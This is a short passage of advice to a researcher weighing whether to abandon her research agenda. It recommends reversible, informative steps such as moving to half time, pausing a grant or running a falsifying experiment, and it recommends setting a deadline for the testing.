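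Six months of hesitation would lose her more than two percentage points, and more if she works badly while torn. So she should prefer reversible steps that also tell her something. She can move to half time, ask her funder whether she may pause the grant, or spend two weeks on the alternative while keeping her code and data in working order. On the old agenda, she can skip the experiments she knows how to do and run the one most likely to show that the approach won't work. She can wait for the results before resigning or announcing that the approach has failed.

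The testing also needs a deadline, or it becomes a respectable way for the researcher to avoid deciding. If the tests still disagree by then, she can choose whichever option would be easier to undo.
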